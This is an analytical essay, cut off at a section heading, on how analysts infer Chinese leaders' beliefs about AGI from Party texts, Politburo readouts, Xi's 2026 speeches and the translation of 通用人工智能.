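# Inferring what China's leaders believe about transformative AI from official texts

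## The question, the texts and what would count as evidence

Analysts outside China can rarely ask its leaders what they expect from artificial intelligence, so they read speeches, plans, meeting summaries, Party journals and the remarks of company founders. They try to infer whether the leaders think machines will match or surpass human abilities, how soon, and with what dangers. Analysts often disagree about what the same passage shows.

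On one reading, Beijing is working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* gives the fullest version of this reading, arguing that AGI has moved from an implicit aim to an explicit one since 2017, and that the campaign to spread AI through the economy is the other half of the same project.

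On the other reading, Beijing sees AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and wants it used everywhere. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee flatly that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), written for general readers, similarly describes officials as fixed on domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

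New documents have not settled the question. The 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026) has a clause about exploring paths to "general AI", a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A few weeks later, Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". In an online forum thread, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one reader pointed out that AGI got less than half a sentence in 140 pages and guessed that the drafters did not understand what they were writing about. Another answered that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017.

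For some years, specialists considered the adoption reading more likely to be right, but it has lost support. Thompson (2026) consulted a dozen experts and, in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports weakening certainty that China is not "AGI-pilled" (slang for convinced that AGI is coming soon). Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, uses the milder term "AGI-curious".

### Five propositions in one

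Some of the disagreement is about terms. AGI has a fairly stable meaning, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* uses a close variant of it, human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the economy, science or military power, which would be comparable to or larger than those of the industrial revolution.

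Machines well short of AGI might transform an economy if enough factories and laboratories used them. In July 2026 China's top leader introduced AI by first referring to the steam engine, electricity and the internet (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Taken literally, that is close to a belief in transformative AI, but it has no bearing on AGI. A leadership could therefore believe in transformative AI and care mainly about adoption, in which case each camp would be half right.

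Someone who claims that "the leadership believes in transformative AI" may have any of these in mind:

1. AI matters greatly to national wealth and power (importance).
2. AGI can be built (feasibility).
3. It will arrive soon, in years rather than decades (nearness).
4. The first to reach it gains a lead that rivals cannot undo (decisive advantage).
5. It could escape human control (loss of control).

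Believing that AGI is near implies believing that it is feasible, but few of the other beliefs on the list imply one another. Chan's newsletter essay quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, arguing that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical path once somebody has shown that it works. Someone who agrees with him could expect AGI in five years and still see no reason to rush. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson interviewed, thinks the competitive pressure between China and the United States is real but doubts that crossing some threshold of superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage.

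Analysts nonetheless offer evidence for one proposition as evidence for another all the time. The official summary of a Politburo session on AI in April 2025 is a good place to watch it happen. In the translation, CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi talks of seizing a critical moment to "win superiority in the field of AI", and of breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. The Jamestown Foundation analysis takes this, coming after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". But the remark is about importance. Whether AGI can be built does not come up. Competitive language of this sort is also old: the State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage" in AI back in 2017, as DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) renders it,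 five years before ChatGPT. (A first-mover advantage in an industry is also a much smaller thing than a decisive one.)

Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same summary, that Beijing puts adoption ahead of AGI. Rinehart quotes at length the passages on industrial integration, international cooperation and policy support, but leaves out the one on basic theory and advanced chips. Even with that passage restored, inferring beliefs from priorities would be shaky, because a government can expect AGI within ten years and still tell its ministries to put today's models into factories. An article in The Wire China, prompted by the release of two strong Chinese models in 2026, calls it a misconception to infer from China's focus on deployment that its leaders don't believe in AGI.

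Some definitions of AGI combine separate beliefs, which makes evidence about any one of them hard to interpret. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who argued in The Wire China that China is not racing to AGI, define AGI as the point where machines match or outperform people on most cognitive tasks, "thereby creating crucial strategic advantages" for whoever gets there first. Under that definition, a sign that Beijing doubts the advantage looks like a sign that it doubts AGI. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published a staged debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. A footnote there defines "AGI-pilled" as believing that AGI is feasible, will arrive within years and justifies large-scale investment. By that definition, a leader who was sure AGI would arrive by 2050 would not count as AGI-pilled, just like a leader who thought AGI was nonsense.

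Only one of the Believer's arguments in that debate legitimately infers one proposition from another. Chinese thought leaders have voiced fears of existential risk from AGI, and nobody fears a machine they consider impossible. But thought leaders are not the leadership, and their fear doesn't show when they expect AGI. Official talk of "control" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, notes that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She finds Xi's explicit mention of "loss of control" in July 2026 new and interesting, but does not think it clearly expresses the worry that AI safety researchers have.

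Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, treats timing, winner-take-all thinking and whether AI marks a break in human history as separate questions, and finds little official sign of any of the three.

### Who the leadership is, and what it publishes

Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, proposes two questions for anyone who wonders how AGI-pilled China is: "what do you mean by AGI, and who do you mean by China?" Defined narrowly, "China" means a small group of leaders. The Chinese Communist Party, headed by general secretary Xi Jinping, stands above the state. Below Xi, the Politburo, made up of roughly two dozen senior officials, sets the main lines of policy. The State Council, the government's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns those lines into programmes. Ministries such as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then write the detailed rules and run the funding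 rounds.

This group excludes company founders, professors and city governments, although they often appear in arguments about it. The Jamestown Foundation piece cites a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is now a certainty as one sign that the Party-state "views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary", but the statement expresses the chief executive's view of Alibaba's business.

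Seven texts come up again and again:

| Date | Text | Genre |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council plan |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session on AI | Readout |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | Readout |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Readout |
| August 2025 | AI Plus | State Council opinions |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | National five-year plan |
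| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Speech, full text |

The texts do not carry equal authority. A speech by the general secretary ranks highest, because every official below him has to show that they are acting on it. Full texts can be hard to get, though. Arcesati points out that Xi's richest earlier remarks on AI came in Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. The July 2026 speech is an exception, because Xinhua, the state news agency, published it in full. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the official summary of the same event. Xi was addressing foreign guests, so the passages on sharing and cooperation should be read with care.

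The readout, an official summary of a meeting, comes next. Officials word it carefully, but they also choose what to omit. At a Politburo study session, an expert lectures and Xi then speaks. CSET's translators say these sessions happen about every six weeks, each on a single subject, and count only two on AI, in 2018 and 2025. At that pace, about fifty sessions on other subjects took place between those two. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture in April 2025. An analyst would want to know what, if anything, he told the Politburo about AGI, but Xinhua gave the lecture one sentence and added that the Politburo "listened studiously".

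Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, says Politburo study sessions inform the leaders and let Xi signal a direction to an industry. The signal can have an effect. In an example from ChinaTalk, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session on blockchain in its own guidance two years later. Ordinary Politburo meetings differ from study sessions because members take decisions at them. Chan's newsletter calls the April 2023 meeting a study session, which CSET's count rules out. The error is small, but it makes a statement from a decision-making meeting look like one from a study session.

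A five-year plan binds the whole state and passes through the Party's Central Committee, the government and the national legislature. It also has to cover everything from grain to pensions, so it may give any one technology only a single clause. Qian observes that the new plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. Plans and opinions from the State Council rank a step lower and go into far more detail. The 2017 plan sets targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Its goal for 2030 is for China to be the world's primary AI innovation centre, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. These are targets for officials to meet, not forecasts of what machines will be able to do.

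A ministry notice is binding only within the ministry's remit, but it can show how the bureaucracy understood an order from above. For example, ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that after the Politburo mentioned general AI in 2023, the industry ministry listed it in a funding round alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse.

Newspaper commentary ranks lowest and is the most uneven. An article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, may explain what a higher text left vague or give one professor's opinion, and readers can't always tell which. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, carried a warning that AI could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) found in *Trump on superintelligence* that some might take the warning for the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

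A text's authority is the degree to which officials must follow it, and a text that everyone must follow need not be candid. Official vocabulary can also change by decree. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and gave regulators 60 days to work out what the new term meant. An analyst in Beijing would be wrong to conclude from this that Washington thought it already had superintelligence, and analysts in Washington could make the same mistake when reading Chinese texts. China's foreign ministry had already said that it "respects" Trump's switch and "attaches importance" to it, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports, but that statement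 also reveals little about what anyone believes.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a reader

A text is evidence that China's leaders hold a belief when the text is more probable if they hold it than if they do not. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. After reading the text, an analyst's odds that the leaders hold the belief should equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

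Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the leadership believes AGI is near. A new plan then appears with a warm phrase about the opportunities of general AI. The phrase would appear with probability 0.9 if the leaders hold the belief, but because it is fashionable, it would still appear with probability 0.7 if they don't. In 100 such situations, the leaders would hold the belief in 30, and the phrase would appear in 27 of those. It would also appear in 49 of the other 70. The leaders would therefore hold the belief in 27 of the 76 situations where the phrase appears, or about 36%. The analyst has learned very little, because the phrase is only about 1.3 times (0.9/0.7) as likely to appear when the leaders hold the belief as when they don't.

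As another invented example, suppose the state commandeers the country's largest private data centres for one enormous training run. Even a leadership that believed AGI was near might well not do this, so we can set the probability at 0.4. A leadership without that belief would almost never do it, so we can use 0.05. Out of 100 cases, the act would then occur in 12 with the belief and 3.5 without it, which raises the analyst's 30% to about 77%. The act is less likely than the phrase under either assumption, but it is much stronger evidence because it is eight times as likely with the belief as without it.

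With the same numbers, the 30% falls to about 13% if the fashionable phrase is missing, a much bigger change than its presence produced. Chan relies on this kind of argument in noting that Xi did not mention AGI at the April 2025 session. The strength of that argument depends on how likely a leader who expected AGI would have been to use the word and to let Xinhua print it.

Chinese officials repeat fixed formulas, known as *tifa*, word for word because it is their duty. If the phrase appears in five documents, four of them may be copies that add almost no evidence. An analyst who counts all five as separate evidence, and so raises the 30% to 60%, may be overcounting.

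No one has values for these probabilities, so in practice people argue over what they should be. Cost alone doesn't settle the argument. ChinaTalk's Believer points to the $47 billion third round of China's state semiconductor fund, and the Skeptic replies that narrower economic or military concerns could justify the same spending. If so, the ratio for nearness is close to 1, however large the sum. The ratio for importance is a good deal higher.

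## Leaders' speeches and plans: reading formulaic Party language

When China's leadership has settled a question, it announces the result in a *tifa*, a fixed phrase that officials repeat word for word. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a guide written for the American research institute RAND, Wang (2025) calls this language a code, though not a secret one. The people who most need to understand the code are the officials who will carry out the policy.

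The exact wording matters partly because an order could change as it passes down through the many layers of a very large organisation. The Party also regards Marxism as a science and its own determinations as scientifically accurate, so in its view a reworded determination is a different one, and probably wrong. Wang quotes a *People's Daily* article from 1978: "A minute difference in tifa is a massive difference in theory." When the leadership decided in 2013 to give markets more room, it changed one adjective, calling the market's role in allocating resources "decisive" instead of "fundamental".

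Many slogans are not tifa. Wang gives four characteristics that almost all tifa share, and the demand that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) can be tested against them. First, a tifa carries a political judgement, and officials state it verbatim. These three adjectives appear in the same order in the Politburo readouts of 2018 and 2025 and in Xi's speech of July 2026. Second, a tifa has a clear line of authority back to the Party's leaders or to a body they have empowered, so a phrase that a chief executive makes popular does not qualify, however many people use it. Third, Party organs distribute it to their members. Fourth, it often describes a contradiction between two aims or claims to resolve one. The three adjectives do this only when paired with another phrase, "an integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全), whose first word, *tongchou*, means planning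 two things as a single whole.

None of the main leadership texts on AI has a fixed phrase of this kind about when AGI will arrive.

Once the Party introduces a tifa, officials repeat it in public to show their loyalty, a practice called *biaotai*. Few have much choice, because silence can look like dissent. Wang cites a local official who told a researcher that a report to superiors "is not a good report" if it leaves out the designated projects. Xi has complained about cadres who do no more than memorise the phrases.

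The AI texts are studied and repeated in the same way. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a study guide for all staff and students, lists the readout of the April 2025 Politburo session third among twelve compulsory readings. The optional readings include an article by Gao Wen, the professor who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, on how to understand Xi's remarks on the subject. People's Daily (2026) printed the World AI Conference speech in its overseas edition the day after it was given. Four weeks later, Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) opened with Xi's four questions about life with thinking machines, almost word for word. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, by the scholars Xue and Chen (2026), later appeared on the *People's Daily* theory page and also began from the speech.

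Newspapers, professors and one or two universities expressed agreement with Xi's themes that August. They would have done so whatever he or they privately thought, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Repetition is better evidence of whether the leaders have agreed. From 2002 the Party's declared top priority was development. In 2014 Xi began trying out phrases that put national security on the same level, but for years few others used them. The Central Committee's 2015 communiqué and the 13th Five-Year Plan both kept development first. Wang searched Chinese newspapers for the phrase about an integrated approach, which eventually became standard, and found it 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021.

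So a five-year plan, which is a collective document, can differ from what the general secretary wants. The clause on exploring "general AI" in the March 2026 plan is therefore better evidence of what the leadership could agree to pursue than of what Xi expects. The case also shows that the method is slow. An analyst in 2014 could not have known that officials were holding back, because the gap became visible only when the flood of 2020 ended it. Wang thinks tifa can show what the Party has done and sometimes why, but rarely what it will do next.

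### How stock phrases mislead

Some of the Party's most urgent-sounding language is also its most routine. After the 2018 study session on AI, Bishop (2018), who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, concluded that the Party clearly saw AI as the main technological battleground of the future, and that the winner would have "massive economic, social and military advantages". Bishop reported that the session's stated goal was to seize the commanding heights.

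Xi uses similar language to promote many technologies. In October 2021 he urged the Politburo to "seize the commanding heights of future development" in a session on the digital economy, according to *Politburo Discusses Digital Economy at Its Monthly 'Study Session' on October 18*, from CCAS, an Indian research centre on China. Two years earlier he described blockchain as an important breakthrough for independent innovation in core technologies, according to CCAS's *China-Xi Jinping Presides over Politburo Study Session*. In January 2026 he spoke about "future industries", and the translation in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) uses the phrases "seizing the high ground" and "securing the initiative". Those industries include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, AI-equipped robots and 6G mobile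 networks, according to the full text of the speech, Xi's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026).

Bishop may well have been right about how the Party sees AI, but the phrase can't establish that, because Xi also applies it to hydrogen. How the phrase reads in English also partly depends on the translator. CSIS translates it as "seizing the high ground", while *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), the English version from the state news agency Xinhua, has "gaining a competitive edge", which is ordinary business language.

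Judging a subject's importance by counting words is another bad habit. After the Party congress of 2022, many analysts noted that "security" (安全, *anquan*) appeared 91 times in Xi's report, up from 54 in 2017, and some inferred that security now outranked subjects mentioned less often. Wang objects that a phrase's importance depends on its place in authoritative documents and on how widely officials adopt it, not on how often it appears in one document. In 2012, the Central Party School's newspaper had already warned its readers against counting words.

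David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Party language, criticised the 2022 charts in detail in an essay called *Buzzword Babble*. Several of them tracked *minzhu* (民主), "democracy". In Xi's report the two characters appear in "democratic centralism", which in practice is much more centralised than democratic, and in a phrase about democratising international relations, which is a complaint about Western dominance. They also appear together by chance in 人民主体地位, "the main status of the people", where 民 belongs to the word for "people" and 主 to the word for "main". *Wenti* (问题) can mean "problem" or "question", so it is hard to say what a rise from 37 to 43 would signify. *Anquan* covers national security, safety at work and reliable supply chains.

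Bandurski advises counting whole phrases. By that measure, mentions of "national security" had still risen by 60%, so the crude count happened to get the direction of change right.

The Chinese text of Xi's July 2026 speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), uses *anquan* ("safety" or "security") nine times, and a chart of word counts could make him look preoccupied with AI safety. But three of the nine are in one sentence, where Xi objects to countries that overstretch the idea of national security and put their own security above everyone else's. Another is in the phrase "common security". "Loss of control" (失控), the phrase that specialists found most interesting in the speech, appears only once.

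Even good analysts can mistake repeated language for new language when they read a text without its predecessors. In the April 2025 readout, Xi called for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, in DigiChina's *Forum* on that session, thought that such concrete directives signalled imminent regulation. Xi used the list again in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the new speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China cited the monitoring and emergency systems in predicting tighter rules, and Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group singled out the early-warning system as notable. But the list was fifteen months old by then and had also appeared, character for character, in Xi's January speech on future industries. Its third use shows that the idea has become settled policy, but is poor evidence that Xi had grown more worried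 since the spring of 2025.

Many tifa pair two aims that pull against each other, and quoting only one makes a balanced statement look like a preference. In the April 2025 readout, AI brings an "unprecedented opportunity for development" and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer quoted the second half and called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. It may have been, but someone who wanted to portray Xi as bent on growth could have quoted the first half just as fairly.

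China's official translators did something similar in July 2026. In Chinese, Xi says that China always gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重), one of the slogans he tried out in 2014. The official English has China laying "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". This drops the equal weighting and mentions development only as the area in which China emphasizes safety and security. An analyst who worked only from the English would classify this as a safety-first remark.

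### The April 2025 session beside its predecessor

DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the October 2018 readout makes it possible to separate what Xi inherited in 2025 from what was new.

| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A strategic technology leading a new technological revolution | The same |
| Where breakthroughs must come | Theories, methods, tools and systems | Basic theory, methods and tools |
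| Competition | Gain the initiative; occupy the high ground | Grasp the initiative; win superiority |
| Self-reliance | Core technologies in "our own hands" | The same, with high-end chips and basic software named |
| Risk | "Potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Safeguards | Laws, institutions and ethics | The same, plus monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | No passage on cooperation | AI as an international public good; help for the Global South |

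The wording in the first three rows is nearly all carried over from earlier Party language. This weakens the Jamestown Foundation's analysis, which treated the passage on basic theory, methods and tools as a tacit endorsement of AGI. Xi had asked for almost the same breakthroughs in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. If anything, the 2018 version was bolder, since Xi wanted "transformative and disruptive" breakthroughs and urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" beyond the technological frontier. Reading such language as an endorsement of AGI would imply that Xi endorsed it in 2018 and had cooled on it slightly by 2025, which is implausible.

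The passage also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that Xi names a weakness and a few lines later tells people to fix it. English readers could easily miss this because CSET's translation omits the sentence that names the weakness. In that sentence, which appears in the Chinese readout as Guiyang Evening News (2025) printed it, Xi acknowledges that China still has weak points in basic theory and key core technologies. Without it, the translation's next words, about facing "disparities" head-on, have nothing to refer to.

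The new material is in the lower rows. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, told DigiChina that the leadership had never before called the risks of AI "unprecedented". They also found it unusual for such a readout to give safety a whole paragraph rather than a sentence or two. They looked for precedents and found similar mechanisms for monitoring and emergencies in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan revised two months before the session. They concluded that Xi had amplified the existing line on safety without redirecting it. This seems about right. Xi named no specific danger, so the paragraph could cover anything from deepfakes to human extinction.

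Other contributors to the same forum went further. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, read the session as confirming that China thinks it can win through adoption, without racing to AGI. The readout's headline, in which Xi wants AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications", supports the claim about adoption but doesn't show whether he thinks AGI is worth racing for. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society focused on the chips and software, which he saw as a reply to American export controls, and concluded that it was "game on for AI supremacy". Chips were indeed new to the text, but almost any government under an embargo would want its own supply, whether or not it had a view on AGI.

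Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute saw tacit support for AGI, partly in Xi's phrase about a "paradigm shift". The original Chinese (科研范式变革) refers to an AI-led change in how scientists do research. That is a large ambition for AI as a scientific tool, so it is relevant to transformative AI, but it has little bearing on whether machines will match people at everything. Costigan also drew on newspaper articles, in which "paradigm shift" does sometimes refer to leaps in AI itself.

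The fact that the session took place is also not very significant, since about a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions have been on technology, according to the count in Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026).

### What it shows that Xi did not mention AGI

Helen Toner of CSET made the most careful version of the argument from omission. She noted that the April 2025 readout did not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an old-school specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition. She inferred that the leaders did not want to focus on these ideas in front of an external audience, and "perhaps in their own thinking as well".

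Toner's list of missing items is longer than that, however, and the rest of it weakens the case. The readout also had no large language models, no generative AI and no agents. DeepSeek's models had astonished the industry only three months before, and Xi and his colleagues were following AI closely, as Triolo points out. Nobody supposes that the Politburo sat through an afternoon on AI without a thought for language models. If Xinhua's summary could leave those out, it could leave out AGI too. (The genre doesn't forbid technical terms, either. Deep learning is in the 2018 readout.)

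Outsiders have only that summary, and a later case shows that a summary can leave out specific risks Xi named. In the readout of the Politburo's 30 January 2026 session on future industries, translated by CSIS, Xi tells officials to "guard against related risks". The Party journal *Qiushi* later published the speech in full, in an issue that Sinocism's *Qiushi 2026 Issue 11* (2026) dates to 1 June. In the full text Xi tells officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, listing "technological loss of control" (技术失控) first, then ethical lapses and the abuse of data. An analyst relying on the readout in February could have wrongly concluded that Xi had not mentioned loss of control.

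The editors cut other remarks from that readout too, mostly blunt ones. They left out Xi's remark that China still had quite a few weaknesses, his call for extraordinary measures to end technological chokeholds, and a warning to local governments not to waste money chasing fashionable projects. If editors did the same in April 2025, a startling remark about AGI would have been among the likelier cuts. This is a guess, and there is no sign that Xi made such a remark.

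The absence of a phrase means little unless the phrase was customary. Bandurski points out that "political reform" had appeared in the report to every Party congress since 1987, even when the idea was out of favor, but was missing in 2022. Someone must have decided to remove it. AGI has no such history of regular use. It was also absent from the 2018 session, and the Politburo's single mention of "general AI", in April 2023, came from a different kind of meeting.

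Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a leadership that thought AGI was near would use the term in a study-session readout 15% of the time, and one that didn't would use it 5% of the time. A mention would then be quite strong evidence of the belief, since it would be three times as likely if the leadership held it. But silence is likely either way, at 85% and 95%. An analyst who first thought there was a 30% chance that the leadership held the belief should lower that to about 28% if the readout doesn't mention AGI.

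The omission is much more informative about what officials were being told to do. If the leadership had decided on a position on AGI and wanted officials to act on it, this text was an obvious place to state it, because universities and ministries would be studying it within weeks. So in April 2025 the Party probably had no settled line on AGI for its officials to repeat. Even that inference was of little use for predicting later policy, since "general AI" was in the five-year plan eleven months later.

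### Xi's speech of July 2026

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi made four proposals to the assembled governments, on openness, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. In the second, he asked them to take seriously the "inherent and secondary" risks of AI (内生和衍生风险), to prevent misuse, and to make sure that AI "is always under human control". Just before the end of the speech, he returned to the subject of control, saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures to prevent loss of control. The Chinese sentence uses a "the more … the more" construction.

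Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She thought the word "inherent" might mean that he worries about flaws in the models' design, and allowed that he might be more anxious than before about unpredictable behaviour. But she did not equate this with the worries of AI safety researchers, partly because an essay in *Qiushi* the day before had used a wider idea of human control that includes people's judgement and sense of themselves. She suspected that the leadership was leaning towards this wider idea.

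Lu was more struck by the passage's placement. Earlier speeches had put safety near the bottom or given it "a dutiful nod", but this one made it prominent. Lu attributed the change to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the most advanced systems as a remote problem. Now that they are close to the frontier, Lu argued, China has to engage with everyone else's worries if it wants to lead. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

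Schaefer hardly discussed what China's leaders believe. She expected more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. She also expected continued support for open-source AI, because it makes other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

These three readings are more or less compatible because they answer different questions: what Xi fears, why he is talking about it now, and what regulators will do next. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains something closer to a real disagreement. Triolo called the reference to safety "groundbreaking" and passed on a leading safety researcher's quip that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended the conference, reported from conversations with people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant control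 of information, and thought that proposals about loss of control would make no progress with them. Both could be right, because a general secretary's phrase can go well beyond what his ministries are doing. For this one to become a tifa, the ministries will eventually have to repeat it and write rules around it.

The text supports some of these inferences better than others. It is fair to infer that China's leadership now publicly recognises, at the highest level, that humans could lose control of AI. The closing sentence alone might leave unclear who would lose control of what, but the earlier demand that AI always remain under human control removes most of that doubt. It is also fair to infer that Xi thinks AI is progressing very fast, since he gives speed as the reason for urgency.

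We can infer less from the word "inherent." It distinguishes risks that arise inside the technology from those that follow from it, and a model that invents facts or leaks data has an inherent flaw just as a scheming one does. Loke, Graylin and colleagues render the pair as "internal" and "external" risks and match them to the Western categories of misalignment and misuse. The match is not quite exact, because Xi mentions misuse separately in the same sentence.

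Lu's point about placement should be checked against the audience for each speech. Risk came second out of four in July, which looks like a rise in priority from the April 2025 readout, where it was in the fifth of six paragraphs on Xi's remarks. But when Xi spoke to the Politburo in January 2026, he addressed loss of control in the last of five points. The July event was also a high-level meeting on AI governance attended by foreign dignitaries, where risk would naturally come early. However, Lu notes that Xi had given AI safety more substantive attention a few days before, at a national science conference with a domestic audience.

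Foreign guests affect the content of a speech as well as the order. In January Xi had told the Politburo to seize the high ground and hold on to the initiative. He said none of that in the July speech, which was aimed largely at developing countries. Instead he said AI should be a "symphony" of nations and no country's solo, and offered developing countries 5,000 training places. The difference is no reason to think he had lost interest in winning, because a speech to foreigners is good evidence of how a leadership wants them to see it but weak evidence about anything the speaker would rather they did not hear.

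This objection applies less to the warning about loss of control than to the rest of the speech. The warning is harder to dismiss as a courtesy to foreign scientists and diplomats because Xi had used the same term in January at a closed Politburo meeting, and the next day's readout left it out. He was speaking then about new technologies in general, and the term was one item in a list. But a leader who says the same thing to his colleagues in private and to the world in public is more likely to mean it than one who says it only in public.

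Xi did not mention AGI in July either, and this time we can read the speech itself rather than an editor's summary. He could have used the term. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), a report that a Fudan University centre prepared for a forum at the same conference, opens with a quotation from Xi, and its first section discusses "the approach of AGI" and the urgency of governing AI. Xi instead spoke of "thinking machines". This omission deserves more weight than the one in April 2025, but still not much, because a head of state who expected AGI within five years would have had good reasons not to announce it to foreign delegations.

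## Translation: does the Chinese term mean AGI or general-purpose AI?

The closest term to "AGI" in China's leadership texts is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). Translators have to choose between "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI", or avoid the choice with "general AI", before anyone can ask what the leaders believe about either. Their choices have differed, and some writers have used two versions in the same article.

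In the Chinese term 通用人工智能, 通用 combines 通 ("through", "throughout") with 用 ("use") and describes something for general use or common to many cases. 人工 means "man-made" and 智能 means "intelligence", and together they form the everyday Chinese word for AI, so a Chinese reader sees an adjective in front of a complete noun. English speakers can put the adjective between the two words, as in "artificial general intelligence", where it clearly describes the intelligence. In the Chinese word order, 通用 could describe either the intelligence, meaning a mind that can take on any task, or the product, meaning a tool that suits many jobs.

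The opposite of 通用 is 专用 (*zhuanyong*), "for a special use". 专用人工智能 is specialised AI, such as a program that only plays Go or only recognises faces. This contrast doesn't settle the translation, because specialised AI is the opposite of both general-purpose AI and AGI. A chatbot that translates letters and writes code isn't specialised, and neither is a machine that matches people at every intellectual task.

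Some analysts base their reading of the Chinese term on 用, the character for "use". In DigiChina's forum on the 15th Five-Year Plan, Johanna Costigan argues that the term attaches generality to what the tool is for, whereas American definitions of AGI emphasise human-like intelligence. The character is weak evidence for this distinction, because 通用 is also the standard Chinese for "General" in General Motors and General Electric, and people don't think about the etymology when they use those names. The literal words don't determine what the English phrase means either. As a commenter in the thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out, nothing in the words "artificial general intelligence" implies a machine that beats people at everything. English speakers know that it can mean this only from the way other people use it.

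William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, think usage settles the question in favour of AGI. They told Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said that he preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but kept AGI because people might misconstrue "GAI". Hannas and Chang add that the thousands of Chinese AI documents their team has studied use the two terms interchangeably and often print "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

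This is good evidence that the term can mean AGI, and probably settles what it means in a research paper on the subject. Some official writers have clearly used it that way too. Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* cites a 2019 op-ed in the newspaper of China's top prosecution office on how to assign criminal responsibility for "AGI robots". The term must mean more than a versatile tool there, since the robots might be guilty of crimes. But Wang coined the phrase for a small research community, and by 2023 ministries, city governments and firms selling chatbots were all using it. Thousands of documents by all sorts of authors show how the term is usually used, but the dispute is about a few clauses written by unusually careful drafters. The "AGI" in parentheses would help a great deal, but the drafters left it out of all three clauses that matter most.

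### The term in 2017, 2023 and 2026

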